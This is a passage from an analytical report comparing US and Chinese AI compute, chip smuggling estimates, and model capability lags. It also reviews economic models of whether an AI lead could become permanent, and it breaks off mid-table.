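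The customs estimate is the best of the three for comparing the computing power located in each country, because it is the most recent and has the widest coverage. The ownership count is better for judging which companies can decide how to use the chips.

### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggling makes China's total much less certain. In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median was about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

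The researchers approached the problem from two directions, since a smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. To study how chips left, they compiled allegations from US indictments and investigative journalism. The cases came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them made up nearly nine-tenths of that total:

- The US Justice Department accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China, though it also says that most of the servers went there.
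- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 were equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Missing chips do not prove smuggling, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

To estimate how much smuggling had gone undetected, the researchers assumed that investigators had probably found about a quarter of the total, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give more than 1.1 million, but the model also deducts false allegations and chips that never reached China. Its median estimate from this approach was about 530,000.

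To estimate sales inside China, they multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024, they assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers, and generally that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. This method gave a higher median, about 700,000 chips, but also a wider range.

Each approach used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a plausible value for every uncertain input and calculates a total. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. Epoch AI combined the approaches by averaging their simulated totals, with more weight on the indictments and other evidence of diversion. The two approaches produced similar totals, which is reassuring, but averaging them also narrows the range. The detection rate is still largely a judgement, and a small change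 in it can raise or lower the estimate by hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents.

Other published estimates give limited independent support to Epoch AI's estimate. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Both are compatible with Epoch AI's range, but ChinaTalk built on the think tank's estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of its method. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, which is so close to Epoch AI's count of 466,000 that it may well be the same estimate.

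Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smugglers have more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials, who might stop them, than from officials in China, where selling the chips is legal. If the missing $3.2 billion bought as much compute per dollar as the hardware in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or more than a quarter of the median smuggling estimate. Some of the gap could have innocent causes, since two countries can record the same goods differently when a shipment passes through a third.

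Adding smuggled chips also brings the ownership and customs estimates closer together. Chinese companies legally owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and the median smuggling estimate adds about 3 percentage points. The total of 8% to 9% is close to the customs figure of about 10%, although the two cover different periods. Across the full range of the smuggling estimate, China's share would be between roughly 6% and 13%, and even the top of that range is less than a fifth of the American share.

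### Horinger and Colossus 2

National totals do not show how much compute a country can apply to a single project. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world.

The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China in the customs estimate, and the gap between these sites is about twice as wide. The gap between sites matters most for training a frontier model, which is easier when many fast chips are close together. It matters less for running models, because separate data centres can serve different users. China could therefore be further behind in its ability to train the largest models than to use models widely. But one pair of sites is weak evidence for that, and a Chinese developer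 could combine several sites or rent a large one abroad.

### The allies with and without the United States

According to the customs estimate, the United States and China together account for 82% of the compute, which leaves about 18% for every other country. The other democratic allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European democracies, must have less than 18%, because that share also includes the Gulf monarchies, India, Singapore and countries with no close ties to Washington.

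The European Union probably holds a small part of the remainder. If its share in the customs estimate is below 5%, as it was in the cluster data, countries outside the EU hold more than 13 of the 18 percentage points. This comparison is rough because the cluster data may have missed many smaller European sites.

The Gulf's importance depends on its share of the world's compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the Gulf monarchies host 4%. The table shows each group's highest possible share, which it would reach if all the remaining compute outside the United States and China belonged to its members.

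| Countries counted | With the Gulf | Without the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| United States and its partners | up to 90% | up to 86% |
| Partners other than the United States | up to 18% | up to 14% |
| China | about 10% | about 10% |

A coalition that includes the United States has a large lead in compute even if no other country contributes any, because American territory alone has about seven times as much as China. Including the Gulf could raise the total a little, though host governments might seize the compute there.

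If the United States is excluded, the Gulf's share could determine which side is ahead. The other democratic allies have more compute than China only if the Gulf and other countries outside the alliance have less than 8 of the remaining 18 percentage points. In the illustration, the Gulf alone has 4. Smuggling could reduce the margin further, because some chips recorded by customs as being in a country such as Malaysia may now be in China. If the estimate has missed smuggled chips that provide 3% of the world's compute, China's share rises to 13% and the remainder falls to 15%. The other democratic allies would then be ahead only if countries outside the alliance had less than 2 points.

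These allies would also control less compute than they host. Some of the data centres on their territory belong to American hyperscalers, which must obey US law, and the allies have no separate claim to the chips inside. An allied government could try to take over such a site in a crisis, but it would still need the company's software and staff to run it and American suppliers to maintain it. For a country worried about losing access to American AI, the useful measure is the compute it could keep running against Washington's wishes, which is smaller than its share in any of the three counts.

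## Comparing each side's AI models

China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, but its best AI models are only months behind. Most 2026 estimates put the lag at three to nine months, while others put the gap in scores at about 3% and treat it as nearly closed. The estimates differ mainly because evaluators test different skills and because a difference in scores does not convert neatly into time.

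### Gaps measured in percentages

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, called the gap between the top US and Chinese models "effectively closed". The best US model was 2.7% ahead in March, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The figure comes from a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

A percentage lead on such a leaderboard means little by itself. Suppose the leader has 1,500 points and the runner-up has 1,460, a lead of 2.7%. Under the rating formula used in chess, voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the lead to 1.6%, but voters would choose the leader just as often. Votes are also a poor measure of how well models do difficult work, because few voters can check a long proof or a large program.

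Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the gap between US and Chinese AI models at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It put the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. A gap like this can shrink because the weaker model has improved or because the test has become too easy, since two models that both score close to full marks can't be far apart.

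### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI measures the gap as a length of time. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply scores on it rise with ability, then finds the ability score that best fits all of a model's results. This puts old and new models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

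By this index, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Even on one index, the lag depends on which models are compared. Kimi K2.6, which China's Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 about eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier. American models therefore passed Kimi's level between those two releases, which puts the lag between five and eight months. Kimi's score is also uncertain, with a range of 148 to 159.

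The best score on the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A seven-month lag is therefore a much larger gap in ability than it was in 2023, and a country's models could fall further behind even if their lag in months stayed the same.

### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from spring 2026, lags behind American models range from about two months to about eight. On DeepSeek's own test scores, it matched American models that were about two months old. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the lag at about eight months.

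CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. They covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the set-up worked.

Two of the nine tests were not public. CAISI wrote one of them, PortBench, which requires a model to rebuild a working program in another programming language. The other was a restricted set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Private tests matter because public questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory.

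OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was at most 7 percentage points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the six public tests of mathematics, science and software. But it was 33 points ahead on ARC-AGI-2, 34 on PortBench and 39 on a set of hacking challenges.

CAISI combined these results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

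p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reports models' ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points ahead has odds of 3 to 1, so it solves the task 75% of the time. A model 400 points ahead has odds of 9 to 1, so it solves the task 90% of the time.

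GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points. The table shows how often a stronger model would solve tasks at three levels of difficulty.

| Weaker model solves | Rival 200 points ahead | Rival 400 points ahead | Rival 460 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (hard task) | 25% | 50% | about 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 93% |
| 90% (easy task) | 96% | 99% | 99% |

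With a 460-point difference, the stronger model would lead by about 50 percentage points on hard tasks but only 9 on easy ones. Two careful evaluators could therefore report very different gaps between the same two models. To express the gap as a length of time, CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The closest was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

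### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI works under a US policy of promoting American AI, so it has a stake in the result. Outsiders also cannot check a private test for errors or bias.

The statistics are also open to question. The formula assumes that one ability explains every result, but DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and got less than half its score on hacking. CAISI also gave the five subjects equal weight, although hacking and abstract reasoning each had only one of the nine tests. Each of those two tests therefore counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. Hacking and abstract reasoning were two of DeepSeek's weakest subjects, and CAISI estimated its hacking score from only part of the test.

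These objections cast more doubt on the exact figure of eight months than on the finding that DeepSeek's own tests overstated its model's abilities. The same thing happened with GLM-5.2, whose developer, Z.ai, placed its coding between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, according to NIST, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Epoch AI, a nongovernmental organization, also found an average lag close to CAISI's estimate.

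### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published results for 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. None of the 35 benchmarks tested cyber skills.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested those skills together by having each model attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models completed it six and seven times.

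The testers also gave the models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The leading American models exploited an average of 20 flaws to run any code they chose, the most serious result possible, while Kimi K3 did this with none. The comparison is limited because the simulated network had no active defenders and the testers ran only a few of their usual tests on Kimi K3.

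On a wider range of skills, Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier. The blogger scaling01 estimated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary Epoch score. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which were among Kimi K3's strengths, made up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index.

These are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago American models could do what Chinese models can do now. A forward-looking lag measures how long China will need to match today's best American model, and it is longer than the backward-looking lag if American models are improving faster than Chinese ones. Based on the trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, scaling01 predicted that one of the two would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview around the end of December 2026, almost nine months after its launch.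 The trend for Chinese models as a whole implied a lag of 11 months. The forward-looking lag is the better guide to how long an advantage from a new model lasts, but it depends on a forecast.

### Whether the lag is growing

The lag appears to have narrowed between spring and summer 2026.

| Chinese model | Lag | Skills tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (spring 2026) | about 8 months | Five subjects | CAISI |
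| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | about 6 months | Four subjects, without abstract reasoning | NIST |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | about 4 months | Cyber only | NIST |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Epoch AI's index, preliminary score | scaling01 |

Part of the fall from eight months to six may come from the change in tests, because CAISI left out a subject in which DeepSeek had done badly. The UK results are better evidence of narrowing. UK AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (reported in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap was somewhat longer for multi-step attacks.

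Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found instead that the gap had widened slightly. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026, compared with three in their October 2025 estimate. They compared open models with closed ones from any country, but several of the strongest open models were Chinese.

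New American models seem to have reopened the gap in the autumn. On November 1, the research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx, a set of 206 difficult professional tasks, and the best model at the time scored 12%. By November 26, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). No other company's model scored above 10.9%, so the best Chinese model was still below the best American score from the start of the month. Safety filters lowered the American scores by blocking some tasks.

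Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports similar results for tax work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, and the best Chinese model passed 1.6%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model on which Bloomberg Intelligence based its 3% gap, passed 1.2%.

Harder tests can also make an unchanged gap look larger. On version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 and GLM-5.2 scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GLM-5.2*. On version 4.3, which has several different tests, Artificial Analysis gave the same two models 53 and 39, so GLM-5.2's deficit doubled from 13% to 26%. The November results therefore show a large gap on demanding work, but not how many months of lag it represents. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

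A temporary widening of the gap would fit the pattern in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes three periods of progress, each beginning when a leading company found a better way to build models and moved ahead. Others then worked out the method and caught up, taking about half as long with each new period. But the paper measures the time needed to match the first model of each period, and the leading companies had months to improve on that model before open models matched it.

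### Unreleased models

Most public comparisons leave out models that developers are still using only internally. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before it launched to selected partners, according to scaling01. The public got a model of about the same ability, Fable 5, in June, three and a half months after Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview.

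Chinese developers probably hold back finished models for less time than American developers do. One contributor to *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an online discussion, guessed that Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If so, a comparison of public models in early June would have understated the American lead by about three months. Government reviews can delay releases further. US officials held up the newest American models for several weeks over hacking fears, according to The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*.

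An unreleased model can still help its developer's researchers, or a government that has access to it, but not an allied hospital or factory that cannot use it. The part of the American lead that comes from unreleased models therefore matters more for security than for the wider economy.

### Models from other allies

France has the best-documented models among the allies other than the United States, and they trail China's. The French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 134.9. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored 146.8, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January, scored 139.3. The top of the Mistral model's uncertainty range was just below the bottom of DeepSeek-R1's.

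Mistral Large 4, a newer French model, failed every attempt at Surge AI's tax test, as did Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. A test this hard can identify the best models, but it cannot rank these three because they all scored zero.

Companies such as Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and Preferred Networks in Japan also build language models. CAISI's charts cover only American and Chinese developers, so they do not show how these companies compare. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, which implies that these companies' models have been behind the frontier. UK AISI could provide much of the missing comparison by running the same private tests on allied models that it runs on Chinese ones.

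Britain's position depends on how one counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. Epoch AI has listed some Gemini models under both countries in one dataset and under the United States alone in another. If Washington cut off access to American models, Britain would still have many of DeepMind's researchers, but not necessarily the models or the chips.

The allies other than the United States may have more compute than China, but they have no model known to match China's best. That makes them weaker on their own than their share of the world's chips suggests.

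### Researchers and revenue

Chinese researchers have achieved a great deal with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi came out three months later and scored about five points lower. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. It is also easier to match what another developer has already done than to do it first, and some Chinese developers have used distillation, training a model on the outputs of another. Even so, such a small gap in scores is hard to explain without skilled researchers.

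Prominent Chinese researchers consider China weak in original AI work. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China still had to catch up in fundamental AI design and high-end chips. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Such warnings may also be meant to persuade Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia chips, one analyst suggested, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026).

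American companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's sales at more than $65 billion a year, based on its rate in August 2026. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, and even if that doubled again in 2026, as it had every year since 2022, Anthropic's would be about 300 times as large. Z.ai is small by Chinese standards, but Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, which is less than one year of Anthropic's sales. Revenue pays for chips and researchers, so this difference could help keep American models ahead.

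### Who uses the models

China is putting more of its effort into adoption. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the US–China commission that advises Congress, contrasts the American focus on expensive frontier models with China's open models and rapid deployment across its economy. Chinese models accounted for about 41% of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, according to 虎嗅网's *别再问追没追上* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. In China, ByteDance's Doubao chatbot led with 155 million weekly users, but ChatGPT was far ahead worldwide. The article also described Chinese models as less reliable on long tasks and estimated that they would need one or two more years to match American ones at complex programming.

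Some popular measures exaggerate the use of Chinese models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It handled an average of about 2.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day there over 30 days. OpenAI's direct service for developers had handled about seven times as much per day in March. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, handled 14 times DeepSeek's daily volume on OpenRouter. A Chinese model can therefore spread widely while American companies supply the computing power and collect the fees.

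Low prices help Chinese models spread, but the size of their advantage depends on how one measures cost. Chinese models on OpenRouter cost up to 17 times less than American ones, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which summarises a Center for a New American Security report that put China's lag at 3 to 12 months. But a model with cheap tokens may need many more of them to finish a task. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 46 at its lowest effort setting and cost $0.82 per task, while Kimi K3 scored 44 at its highest setting and cost $2.00.

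Limited compute can also hold back adoption. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in 2026 because it did not have enough compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

In ordinary economic work, a country can gain more from wide use than from a better model. If one country's model saves its users 20% of their working time but only 10% of workers use it, the country saves 2% of its total working time. If a rival's weaker model saves 15% but 40% of workers use it, the rival saves 6%.

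Quality matters more in cyber conflict, where a few copies of the best model may be enough. A weaker model can make up some of the difference by trying repeatedly. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt were independent, that rate would give it about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, similar to the chance that one of the best American models succeeds in a single try. But this would take about ten times as many runs, and China is short of compute. Repetition would also help little with tasks that a model almost never completes, such as taking full control through the browser flaws.

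## Judging whether an AI lead could become permanent

Most 2026 estimates put China's best AI models three to nine months behind America's. This gap will matter little if China keeps closing it, but a great deal if it grows. Past leads have tended to shrink. Britain lost its early monopoly in machinery, and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors, as other countries copied the leader. Two studies examine what could make AI an exception. Both start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any work a person can.

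In Bostrom's definition, a country has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines an economic counterpart, in which economic feedback keeps widening a country's lead, so that no policy open to its rival could restore the balance in time to matter.

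Bostrom's term describes how far ahead a country is, while Sytsma's describes which way the gap is moving. A country could therefore have a decisive economic advantage while only slightly ahead. A larger economy also does not automatically bring control over other countries. The US economy is many times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons stop the United States from dictating to it. Economic growth would give the United States that power only if it also produced a way to defeat those weapons.

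### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries that grow at the same steady percentage rate keep the same relative size. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could change this. A country could spend its output on AI systems and robots that act as additional workers. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

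He illustrates the argument with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate equals k times current output. If k is 0.01, an economy of size 2 starts out growing at 2% a year and an economy of size 1 at 1%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share of the total |
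|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

The larger economy's output becomes infinite in year 50 under this equation, so the equation can only describe a period of acceleration before growth reaches some physical limit.

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, 50 years later. As growth speeds up, that constant delay produces a far larger gap in output. Davidson gives a more realistic example, in which one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the other's.

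### Trade, copying and the fear of a later split

The equation treats each country as growing only from its own resources. But countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stood alone while all other countries traded with one another, the other 75% would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest, though less could be enough if the others were divided.

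The United States might pass that mark by leading in AI. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would rise from 25% to about 73%. The same increase would give China two-thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, so it shows only that such a shift is possible.

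An alliance could reach half much sooner. Davidson's figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for the United Kingdom, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. They add up to 50.5%, so the alliance would lose its majority if Canada left. South Korea and Taiwan, which he does not count, would raise the total slightly.

No country makes everything it needs to keep growing. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a leader might accept the loss. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would recover quickly if its economy doubled every year. But the losses might not be equal. The United States depends on Taiwan for fabrication and South Korea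 for memory, so a break with its allies could reduce its output more than theirs. An allied bloc would be better placed because it already contains most of the chip supply chain, although it would still need Chinese minerals.

Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously. A leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can copy it by training their models on another model's outputs or taking apart a chip or robot. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing time, made similar models easier to build.

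Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to spread its technology. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell their AI to, say, German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. Washington could ban those sales, but that would make Americans poorer and might send customers to Chinese suppliers. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely take the form of an American-led bloc extending today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

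How well copying would work depends on how good the followers' AI is. If the leader's AI invented things 100 times faster than people could, the leader would replace a product several times while human engineers abroad were still studying it. If the followers had AI nearly as good, their copying would speed up too. Davidson is least sure about this part of his argument, and a lag of a few months might or might not be short enough for copying to work.

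The members of a winning bloc would also have reason to fear each other. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy and 51 of them outgrew the other 49, a group of 26 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson suggests they might join anyway because they accept the risk, share an ideology that rules out a later split, can use AI to make binding promises, or belong to one country whose government could prevent a breakaway. He finds the shared ideology and the single government most convincing.

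An allied bloc has no single government, so it would have to rely more on shared values and binding promises. The risk that one member outgrows the others is greatest with the United States, which supplies 25 of the bloc's 50.5 percentage points. If leading in AI made its output grow even slightly faster than its allies', it would produce more than half of the bloc's output and could go on to outgrow them too.

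Faster growth alone would not make the lead permanent, because the leader's growth would slow once it reached the limits of technology, and others could then catch up. Davidson argues that a leader could avoid this by claiming new resources first, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might then secure 90% or more of the solar system's energy. This part of the argument is much more speculative than the rest, because it depends on industry in space and on other countries letting one country take most of the resources.

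### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Sytsma's model does not require growth to speed up with size. It follows two economies, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them:

- The technology gap measures how much better the leader's technology makes each unit of work.
- The deployment gap measures how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy.
- The hardware gap measures how much more capacity the leader has to run AI.

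The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of zero means equality. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes a fourfold one.

The leader begins with a temporary head start in all three. After that fades, the gaps change each year as follows:

technology: λx × technology gap + β × usable deployment gap

deployment: ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − τ × hardware shortfall

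hardware: μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

Each λ shows how a gap changes without influence from the others. If λ is negative, copying and competition shrink the gap, and if λ is positive, the gap grows faster the larger it is. The other symbols describe how the gaps affect one another. AI improves through use (β), better AI spreads more easily (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If deployment runs ahead of hardware, the hardware shortfall slows deployment (τ), and only the deployment that the hardware can support improves the technology.

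When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close if both of these conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

If λx and λz are both negative, their product is positive, so the second condition compares the forces that close the gaps with the loop between use and improvement. If the loop is stronger, the gaps widen.

When hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly, the gaps close if all three of these hold:

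λz < τ, λx + λh + μ < 0, and λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ

The first condition always holds in Sytsma's simulations, where λz is negative and τ is positive. The third condition compares catch-up forces with a different loop, in which income pays for hardware, hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology. Slow adjustment of investment delays the lead's effect on income but doesn't change the conditions that compare loops with catch-up.

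In the simulations, the gaps widen whenever λx is positive, regardless of the other values. A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research so much that the leader's technology keeps pulling further ahead.

### One gap that closes and one that widens

Sytsma describes several scenarios, including a "scaling wall", in which AI progress slows and followers catch up quickly. In the "development flywheel", followers also catch up quickly in each individual area, but use and improvement strongly reinforce each other.

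| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.25 each | −0.20 each |
| β (learning from use) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ (better AI spreads further) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| μ (income spent on hardware) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Plentiful hardware: catch-up against loop | 0.0625 > 0.005, so gaps close | 0.04 < 0.81, so gaps widen |
| Scarce hardware: catch-up against loop | 0.06 > 0.0005, so gaps close | 0.02 < 0.09, so gaps widen |

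The remaining conditions hold in both scenarios, so the outcome depends on the comparison in the last two rows. In the scaling wall scenario with plentiful hardware, the gaps eventually halve about every four years. In the flywheel scenario, they double about every year with plentiful hardware and about every four and a half years with scarce hardware. A chip shortage would therefore slow this kind of divergence but not stop it.

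### Which numbers are guesses

Solid evidence supports a few of the model's inputs, such as the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. Sytsma bases others on past technologies and picks the rest from wide ranges because no evidence exists for them.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology gap | −0.30 to 0.50 | Research on how fast knowledge loses value for the bottom of the range; speculation for the top |
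| λz, deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | Adoption of smartphones |
| λh, hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
| μ, income spent on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current cloud spending up to a wartime mobilisation |
| β and ρ, learning and spread | 0 to 1 each | Guesses |
| τ, effect of hardware shortages | 0.1 to 0.9 | Guess |
| AI's productivity compared with a human worker | 1 to 16 times | Guess |
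| Size of each head start | 0 to 1 | Guess |

The top of the range for λx matters most. Sytsma used an estimate that AI software improves at a rate of about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms, or doubles every six months. He assumed that automated research would make progress four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. He also assumed that half of software progress would count towards the technology gap, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after others had copied it. Multiplying these gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5. If the leader kept only an eighth of the speed-up, the top of the range would be about 0.26.

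The model also misapplies this number. It is the speed at which the leader pulls ahead, but the model multiplies it by the size of the existing gap. The result matches the calculated speed only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model therefore understates the effect of automated research when the gap is smaller than that and overstates it when the gap is larger.

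### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain parameter at random from its range. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly, which gives eight combinations with 500 runs each. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If their incomes started equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio.

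The first figure in each cell is for fast investment and the second is for slow investment.

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
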